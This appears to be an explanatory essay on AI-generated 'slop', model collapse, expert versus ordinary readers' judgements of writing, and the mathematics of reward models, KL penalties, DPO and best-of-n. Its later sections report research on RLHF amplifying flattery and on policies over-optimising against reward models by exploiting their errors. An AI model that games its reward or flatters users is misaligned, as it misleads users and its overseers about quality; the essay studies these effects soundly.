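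She could spend one hour on each paper instead. Suppose that, reading this quickly, she accepts 80% of good papers and 20% of poor ones. If the proportion of good papers hasn't changed, she accepts 32 good and 32 poor papers. If all the extra papers are poor, she accepts 16 good and 36 poor. More submissions can therefore hurt a journal's readers even when the average submission is no worse.

In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Matthew Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions for two academic meetings. He thought only one was pure slop, but many showed signs of careless AI drafting, and he found weak papers harder to spot because their prose was competent. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that complex writing in preprints used to go with better papers, but now goes with worse ones among those written with AI assistance.

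Sag sees the beginnings of what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". In Akerlof's example, used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, and the average falls further. Likewise, readers who can't tell careful writing from imitation will discount both, so careful writers have less reason to take care. The process stops if somebody can check quality easily. Sag already uses AI to sort his email, and AI could also check a paper's references, but neither use would show whether the paper was worth writing.

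### Who has paid, and what platforms did

The best-known workplace figures come from a survey of 1,150 American office workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers, published in Harvard Business Review in September 2025. The researchers defined "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. About 40% of respondents said they had received some in the past month, and each instance took them nearly two hours on average to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker. These figures are uncertain, especially the dollar estimate, because they depend on workers' recollections and their guesses about how colleagues had produced a document.

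Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he used the project's records to estimate that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four volunteers reviewed each report, which took them between half an hour and several hours. The project had paid for valid reports but stopped doing so in January 2026. Stenberg did not object to AI itself, and in autumn 2025 he praised a researcher whose AI tools had found dozens of real bugs in curl, because the reports were worth the time it took to read them.

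Platforms have mostly responded with rules that don't require anyone to judge quality. In August 2025, Wikipedia's English-language editors allowed administrators to delete a page at once if it showed plain signs of unreviewed AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for copy-editing one's own text and for translation. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day since 2023.

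The main advantage of these rules is that a moderator can apply most of them in minutes. But they miss a lot, because a careful spammer can delete the chatbot's remarks. They also delay good surveys by unknown authors, which now have to wait for a journal.

### Back into the training data

Developers train new models largely on text from the web, which now includes generated pages. This could lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and gets worse.

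When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every thousand texts, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand texts. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those texts can't learn the phrase or pass it on. Over many generations, this process leaves only typical material.

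In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, quality fell only slightly.

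In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive models on generated data, either replacing the old data each generation or adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total at generation n, and the error it contributes shrinks as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

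On the real web, generated text mostly adds to human text rather than replacing it, since archives keep the old pages. But a developer with a fixed training budget can't use every page, and human text becomes a smaller share of what is available. Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That is a milder failure than producing nonsense, and part of the disagreement is over whether to call it collapse. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody knows whether training on output from many different models does the same damage as training on a single model's own output.

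In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Xing and colleagues gave small existing models further training on posts from X. When they raised the share of junk, meaning short, highly popular posts, from zero to 100%, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from about 75% to 57%. The models increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning, and later training on better data repaired only part of the damage. Because the junk came from a social network, the result shows that bad data can harm a model, but not that AI text is bad data. The 57% figure also comes from training on nothing but junk, which no developer would choose to do.

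Training on generated text does not inevitably lead to collapse. Developers filter their data, and some add generated text on purpose. About 40% of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) was synthetic. GPT-4o wrote much of that material, yet Phi-4 beat it on difficult science and mathematics questions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that training was considerably faster with a mix of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text, but that mixes containing newly generated textbook-style material showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

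These successes depend on selection, which is much easier for synthetic mathematics problems than for essays. Removing everything that looks AI-written is a poor substitute. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, their free detector would throw out more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language, and it would keep filler that people wrote.

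## Whose judgement of quality counts: experts, ordinary readers or each user?

Anyone who collects preference data or filters training text for quality has to decide whose judgement to use. A developer could pay trained writers, survey ordinary readers, or learn from the person who made the request. These judges often prefer different texts, so the choice affects what the policy learns to write.

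### How experts rate creative work

Psychologists often measure creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Several people who know a field rate the same works independently, without being given criteria or a definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, the researcher uses the average as the measure. The method resembles Hume's joint verdict of good critics, but it also checks whether the judges agree. The check can mislead, because judges who learned the same fashions from the same teachers may agree for that reason alone.

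Other psychologists use fixed tests, such as the Torrance tests, in which people think of unusual uses for an object and scorers rate their answers for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted these four criteria to finished stories. Eight people who write or teach fiction proposed 126 measures, which the researchers merged into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a meaning below the surface. Ten other experts, including professors and literary agents, then answered these questions about 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve of the stories came from The New Yorker. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve more from one-sentence summaries of the New Yorker plots.

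The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. These results are outdated, since all three models come from 2023 or earlier. The comparison also favoured the human writers, because the magazine's editors had selected their stories, while the researchers used whatever the models produced. The researchers also had the models repeatedly expand their stories until the lengths matched, which probably hurt the pacing.

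The experts agreed moderately on single questions (average kappa 0.41) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (correlation 0.69). The gap between the New Yorker stories and the AI stories may explain much of that correlation, because two experts who could only tell the two groups apart would still give similar totals. Kappa was also highest, at 0.66, on two tests that few AI stories passed, one for an original idea and one for meaning below the surface. It was only 0.27 on whether the story held together, a test that over half of Claude's stories passed. Experts seem to agree best when works differ widely in quality, as Milton's and Ogilby's do.

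### When readers prefer the imitation

In a 2024 experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Whitman and Plath, and kept the first five poems it wrote for each. They asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five real and five imitations, on a seven-point scale. The imitations scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every imitation scored higher than every real poem. In a companion experiment, people did slightly worse than chance at identifying which poems were written by humans, and about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most.

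Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read all 100 poems and found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in the imitations. He also showed that a simple rule sorts about 88% of the collection correctly. The rule assigns a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The participants could therefore probably have learned the difference from a few examples.

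Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that participants liked the imitations because they were easier to follow, and he says preferring a cheery, shallow poem may be "perfectly reasonable". But he considers it close to an objective truth that the Whitman poem he quotes is better than its imitation. He adds that most of the ten poets weren't writing for mass appeal, and that Kipling or Frost might have done better. The experiment therefore shows that casual readers prefer easy poems to difficult ones, but it doesn't show that they prefer AI poems to easy human ones. Similarly, viewers in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* couldn't tell AI images from human art and liked the AI images more, though this too depends on which human pictures the researchers chose.

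### The same prose before two kinds of judge

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same texts to experts and ordinary readers. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programs in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

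The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, and in others they saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The writers never judged their own work.

The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Let p be the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt. The odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), the odds of choosing its human rival are (1 − p) / p, and dividing the first by the second gives

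OR = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and the squaring makes any preference look larger than it is. The writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality means they chose the human excerpt almost three times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe it as a roughly eightfold preference. The table gives each ratio with the share of choices it implies.

| Judges | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
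|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27% chose AI) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Ordinary readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Ordinary readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which text was better written, but afterwards both preferred the AI's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a paper on the same experiment, reports a larger shift among the experts, who went from preferring the human text in 82.7% of pairs to preferring the AI's in 62%. It counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which exaggerates the preference in the individual votes.

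Ordinary readers also explained their choices differently, mostly citing flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Before fine-tuning, the writers were less likely to choose excerpts that a commercial detector scored as more likely to be AI, but the score was barely related to ordinary readers' choices. The detector identified 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Three measured features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the link between the detector's scores and the writers' choices, so most of what the writers disliked remains unidentified.

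The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o wrote better than the acclaimed authors. It was compared with talented young writers who imitated an author's voice from twenty samples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. A 450-word excerpt also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

### Newer tests with ordinary readers

No one seems to have published a 2026 experiment in which trained writers compare current models' writing with expert human prose. The newer tests use ordinary readers, and their results go in the same direction as those of the older tests, but they are based on very few texts.

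In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the New York Times published a quiz that asked which of two passages read better. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% preferred the AI text. The quiz had only five pairs, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude chose the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026) notes that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

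A Villanova University study published in August 2026 has a similar limit. It involved 1,682 readers but only six stories, three by human authors and an AI version of each, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The readers found the AI versions more engaging. The sample of readers is large enough to measure opinion of these six stories precisely, but three pairs are too few to support a conclusion about fiction in general.

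### Judging the text or judging its origin

In the comparisons between trained writers and AI, the judges didn't know the source of either text. Telling people the source, truly or falsely, changes their ratings. According to Nature Asia's summary of the poetry experiment, Porter and Machery told one group that AI had written all the poems, another that humans had, and a third nothing. People who believed that the poems came from AI rated them lower, whether or not they were right. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, slightly less than the one-point advantage that the imitations' text gave them. If the two effects simply add up, an imitation labelled as AI would still score slightly higher than a real poem labelled as human. The Villanova readers showed the same bias, valuing stories more when they believed a person had written them,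 as CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports.

Labels saying who wrote a text affected readers' judgements long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without naming the poets. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which the students rated a sonnet by John Donne poorly and praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell called bombast. Orwell thought most of them would have revered the sonnet if they had known Donne wrote it.

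Hume would call such an effect prejudice, which he thought good critics must set aside. But people can have reasons to care about origin that are unrelated to the quality of the sentences. A family may want to know that a grandchild wrote the eulogy herself, because the effort is part of what she is giving them. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, writers who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts often lost confidence in their judgement, and some came to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. Learning the source gave them no new evidence about how well the sentences worked, so the experiment alone doesn't show that their first verdicts were wrong.

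Bias against AI authorship probably has little effect on preference data. A rater usually compares two AI answers, so the bias applies to both and can't change which one wins. For the same reason, a reward model can't learn from such comparisons how much people value a human author.

### How predictable is one person's choice?

The largest recent study of individual choices is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject they choose, then picks the better one. By June 2026 the project had collected 50,769 clear choices from 23,707 people in the UK and the US. Prolific sells access to paid human participants, so it benefits commercially if nobody can predict human judgements without asking people.

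Prolific's researchers tried to predict each choice from the conversations, using features such as length, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an AI judge. Their predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then tried three ways to improve on this. First, they had an AI judge read both conversations side by side, and in some runs also gave it the participant's earlier reasons. This changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Second, they looked for hidden groups of people with similar preferences, which didn't help. Third, they had a model explain known choices, turned its explanations into new features, and scored other conversations on those features without revealing the winner. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the explanations had sounded convincing but didn't help predict choices.

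About a third of the choices therefore remained unpredictable, either because people choose inconsistently or because the predictors missed some of their tastes. Showing people the same pairs again would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose inconsistency is the whole explanation, and people have a firm preference in some pairs but choose at random in the rest. If they choose at random in a share c of the pairs, even a perfect predictor is right only 1 − c/2 of the time, so a limit of 66% implies that c is 68%. People would then repeat only 66% of their choices. If they instead have stable tastes that the predictors missed, they would repeat nearly all of them. Prolific plans such a test but hasn't run it.

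Prolific offers another argument that 66% is a natural limit. A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in the five ratings that each participant gives, and Prolific thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. But the 65% measures how closely a person's ratings agree with one another, while the 66% measures how often an outsider can guess the winner, so the two could match by chance.

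Differences between people are real but hard to use for prediction. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. Some people usually prefer one answer on every criterion, while others weigh accuracy against style, and people tend to repeat these habits. A participant's history helped predict whether they would declare a tie, but hardly helped predict which model they would choose. The histories were short, and only 2,386 people had made five or more comparisons. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year has far more data on that person's preferences.

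### Training on one taste or another

Experts are attractive judges because they agree with one another more than ordinary readers do. In the imitation experiment, the trained writers agreed at least moderately about quality, while the ordinary readers' kappas were only 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it. The ordinary readers thus agreed barely more than they would have by chance, so a reward model trained on their choices would have only a weak shared preference to learn. But experts can disagree too, as the copy-editors did when judging slop.

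The main objection to expert taste is that it is narrow. All 28 writers lived in the United States, most were between 25 and 35, and nearly all had gone through the same kind of program. These programs have their own fashions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* describes how the slogan "Show, don't tell" gave way to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A model trained on these judges might learn the taste of one profession at one time and apply it to letters and recipes, where the judges have no special authority. Expert judgements are also expensive, at $7.50 per comparison of quality in this experiment.

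Training on broad preference avoids giving one profession the power to define quality, and it reflects the tastes of the people who will read the text. Critics reply that what many people like at first sight tends to be superficial. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that RLHF makes this worse by rewarding mass appeal, which favours familiar emotions in a competent, conventional form. They took ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition, had GPT-4o reduce each to a one-sentence premise, and had it write a new story from the premise. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more than the originals. Among readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing, 85.1% of votes went to the AI story as the kitschier of the two, compared with 31.8% among those who took it to mean bad art.

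Readers can evidently enjoy a story while recognising its stock emotions. But the design exaggerates the difference between the two sources, because GPT-4o started from premises as general as a parent's guilt over a tragic loss. A human writer given only that one-sentence premise might also have written kitsch.

Prolific's data support ordinary readers' judgement more than the poetry result does. Answers that won by being more effective, without extra length or flattery, outnumbered answers that won on length or flattery alone by about 2.5 to 1. The two results may differ because of the task. People who ask about their own lease can tell whether the answer deals with their problem, but they have little beyond a first impression to go on when rating a stranger's poem. Broad preference may be a better guide for practical answers than for literature, although Prolific used AI judges to measure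 effectiveness.

Experts and the public may also disagree less than they seem to. In that experiment at least, fine-tuning that brought the imitations closer to the expert writers' taste also made them more popular with ordinary readers, who chose the AI text for quality 70% of the time, up from 57%.

Both approaches still apply the same average judgement to everyone. Suppose 60% of families want a plain eulogy and 40% an ornate one. A model trained on their pooled choices may learn to write plain eulogies for everybody and disappoint the other 40%. A personalised reward model could avoid this by taking the user's past choices as input, along with the request and the answer. Readers can differ widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by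 ordinary models. One reader preferred the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. People also differ about some qualities more than others. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters who compared scientific passages with AI-edited versions tended to find the edited ones clearer, but disagreed about which seemed more trustworthy and authentic.

The strongest objection to relying on each user's preference is that users may favour flattering answers. When Prolific held the two competing models fixed, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning, so it would win about 53% of otherwise even contests. The same advantage in effectiveness would win about 56%. Across all models together, the odds ratio for flattery rises to 1.33, though the smaller estimate is safer. Prolific attributes the difference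 to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models lose more often, so they should have lowered the figure.

An advantage of three percentage points is small in a single comparison, but training repeatedly pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward. Pooled data at least include choices by people who dislike flattery. A model trained on one person's choices has no such correction, and it would give the most flattery to the people who most enjoy it. A developer could reduce the risk by personalising only matters on which readers can differ without being wrong, such as length and ornament, and leaving other judges to assess the quality of the content. Separating these preferences from judgements of quality would be hard, because a novelist who likes an encouraging tone may also choose the reply that praises her weak chapter.

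## How does a reward model turn preferences into a score?

Judges, whoever they are, compare two answers and say which is better. To train a policy, a developer needs a score for a single answer that nobody has compared with any other. Developers usually get this score using a formula from 1952, which also shows how raters' mild preference for padding can produce a model that pads almost everything.

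### From pairs to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected its comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,000 requests produced at least about 200,000 comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

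The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a way to turn such comparisons into scores. Their model assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability P that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the gap, which is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose A 62 times in 100, the gap is log(62/38), or about 0.49.

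The Bradley–Terry model puts all answers to a request on a single scale, so the gaps between scores add up. If 62% of raters prefer A to B and 62% prefer B to C, each gap is about 0.49. The gap between A and C is then 0.98, and about 73% of raters should prefer A to C. Real groups may not follow this pattern. When tastes differ enough, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can match those preferences.

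The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number instead of predicting the next token. For each recorded pair, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose 100 raters judge one pair and 62 choose A. The average loss is 0.693 if the two answers get equal scores, 0.664 if A is ahead by 0.49, and 0.887 if A is ahead by 2, because a wide gap is costly on the 38 verdicts for B. Training therefore favours the gap that matches the raters' split. Datasets rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair, so in practice the reward model has to pick up the split from many pairs that differ in a similar way, for example in length.

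### Raising the score, with a penalty

Next, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to score well without moving too far from the starting model. For each request, it tries to maximise the average, over the policy's own answers y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy gives some answer ten times as often as the starting model did, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

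In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, the penalised score r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the higher one would raise the average. Solving for π(y) gives

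π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(score / β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation in a few lines of calculus.

The normalizing constant Z cancels when we compare two answers, so the new ratio of their probabilities is the old ratio times exp(gap / β), where gap is the difference between their scores and β is the weight on the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that the exponential turns small differences in score into very large differences in probability.

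### A lean of 62 to 38

Suppose raters compare two answers about keeping basil fresh. Both give the same instructions, but one adds a sentence about what a wonderful herb basil is. The answers are equally good, and 62 raters in 100 choose the padded one, perhaps because it seems friendlier. The score gap is 0.49. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ratio after training is

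exp(0.49 / 0.1) = exp(4.9) ≈ 134

The trained model gives the padded answer about 134 times for each concise one, or over 99% of the time. A quicker way to get this ratio is to raise the raters' odds, 62/38, to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and gives a more extreme case, in which an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999%.

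If β were 1, the trained model would give the padded answer 62% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. On the same scale of scores, the model would give the padded answer even more often at those values.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this because a single habit adds only a small penalty. Going from 50% padded answers to 99% adds about 0.24 to the average score, while the penalty is only about 0.065. The KL divergence for a choice between two equally likely options can never exceed log 2, so at this β the penalty for always padding is at most 0.07.

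The figure of 134 depends on several assumptions. The raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model must learn their split exactly, and training must reach the optimum, though developers often stop earlier. The starting model must also be equally likely to give either answer, which is the least realistic assumption for two particular texts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the probabilities of two independently generated answers usually differ by a very large factor, especially when their lengths differ. The example works better if it compares two kinds of answer instead of two texts, with every padded answer scoring 0.49 above every concise one. If the starting model padded only one answer in a thousand, the trained model would pad about 12% of them.

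A slight preference among raters can thus become a habit in the model's writing. In the eulogy example, 60% of families want a plain one, and the same arithmetic gives about 58 plain eulogies for each ornate one. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point that raters may hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, yet the trained model may use the same one nearly every time. A 55 to 45 split among raters is enough for the model to use the preferred word 88% of the time.

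However, developers often want this amplification. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Likewise, if 62% of raters spot the correct answer and the rest misread the question, a model that gives the correct answer 99% of the time is much better than one that gives it 62% of the time. Slocum and colleagues compare this effect to majority voting, which removes random error. But the preference data looks the same whether 62% of raters chose an answer because they carefully judged it to be better or because they slightly prefer friendly openings, so training treats both cases identically.

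Training can make a habit more common even when answers with that habit score lower on average. Suppose that the starting model pads half of its answers and that every concise answer scores 0. Half of the padded answers score −1 and the other half score 0.5, so padded answers do worse on average. At a β of 0.1, the trained model still gives about 74 padded answers for each concise one, because it gives almost only the padded answers that score 0.5. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that a trait becomes more common when answers with it have a higher average of exp(score / β) than answers without it, whatever their average score. Whether the extra padding is a fault depends on whether the high-scoring padded answers are really better.

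### What comparisons can't settle

A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one request doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each request. Rafailov and colleagues note that this constant doesn't affect the trained policy either, because it cancels out. Developers set it by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

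This limits the score's use as a measure of quality. A eulogy that scores 3 isn't necessarily better of its kind than an answer about basil that scores 2. And if raters compare two pieces of filler, the data record which one they preferred, but not that both were poor.

The size of the gaps between scores affects the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. For the same reason, published values of β are hard to compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for example, rescaled its scores to have a variance of 1, so a gap of 0.49 no longer corresponds to a 62 to 38 split.

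A more serious problem is that comparisons can't show why raters preferred an answer. If longer answers in a dataset usually contain more information, a reward model that scores length will predict the raters' choices about as well as one that scores information. The two models disagree about long, empty answers, which may be rare in the dataset. But length is easy to produce, so if the reward model has learned to score length, training will push the policy towards those answers.

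Real preference data often don't show why raters chose an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one widely used collection, when only one of two answers was in list format, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the answers with lists may also have been better organised. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. A developer would need pairs that present the same content in different formats.

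### Best-of-n, DPO and written verdicts

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Suppose again that half of the policy's answers are padded and that every padded answer scores above every concise one. The user gets a concise answer only if all n are concise, a 1 in 2ⁿ chance. With n = 7 that is 1 in 128, so selecting the best of seven produces about as much padding as training with a β of 0.1.

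Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If half of the answers were padded and the reward model favored padding by only 51 to 49, picking the best of seven would still return a padded answer 99% of the time. By contrast, training with a β of 0.1 would raise the share of padded answers only to about 60%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the score:

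r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only probabilities from the policy and the starting model, and DPO adjusts the policy directly to reduce it. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it has the same optimum. To match a split of 62 to 38 at a β of 0.1, the policy must again give the padded answer about 134 times as often as the concise one.

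A generative reward model gives a written verdict, and how the developer converts it into a reward matters. Suppose the model always picks the padded answer, and the developer gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. With that gap of 1 and a β of 0.1, the optimal ratio is about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the padded answer, even though the raters were split 62 to 38.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger generative reward models produced better policies, even when the reward model was larger than the policy. A reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs did not by itself predict how useful it was for training a policy, and partly trained reward models sometimes worked better than fully trained ones.

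The older method, training with the Bradley–Terry loss, is still used for writing. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) used it to train a reward model on pairs of answers, one to a full request and one to the same request with some requirements removed, on the assumption that the answer to the full request is better. On a general benchmark, the model came close to a generative reward model whose training was much more complicated.

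### When the score rises and quality falls

In the basil example, the reward model predicts the raters correctly and the policy exaggerates what they liked. Reward models also make outright mistakes, and a policy trained hard to raise its score tends to learn to exploit them. Over-optimisation means raising the score so far that quality, as judged by whoever supplied the preferences, starts to fall.

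In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using different penalties, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less even though the reward model still predicted improvement, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

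*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

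With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, the formula predicts that the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) and that the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

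Random error in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. For quality to drop, the errors must get worse at high scores. The most likely reason, which also underlies the second purpose of the penalty, is that heavily optimised answers look unlike anything the raters compared, so no data constrain their scores.

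DPO leaves out the separate reward model but still suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found curves of the same shape for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

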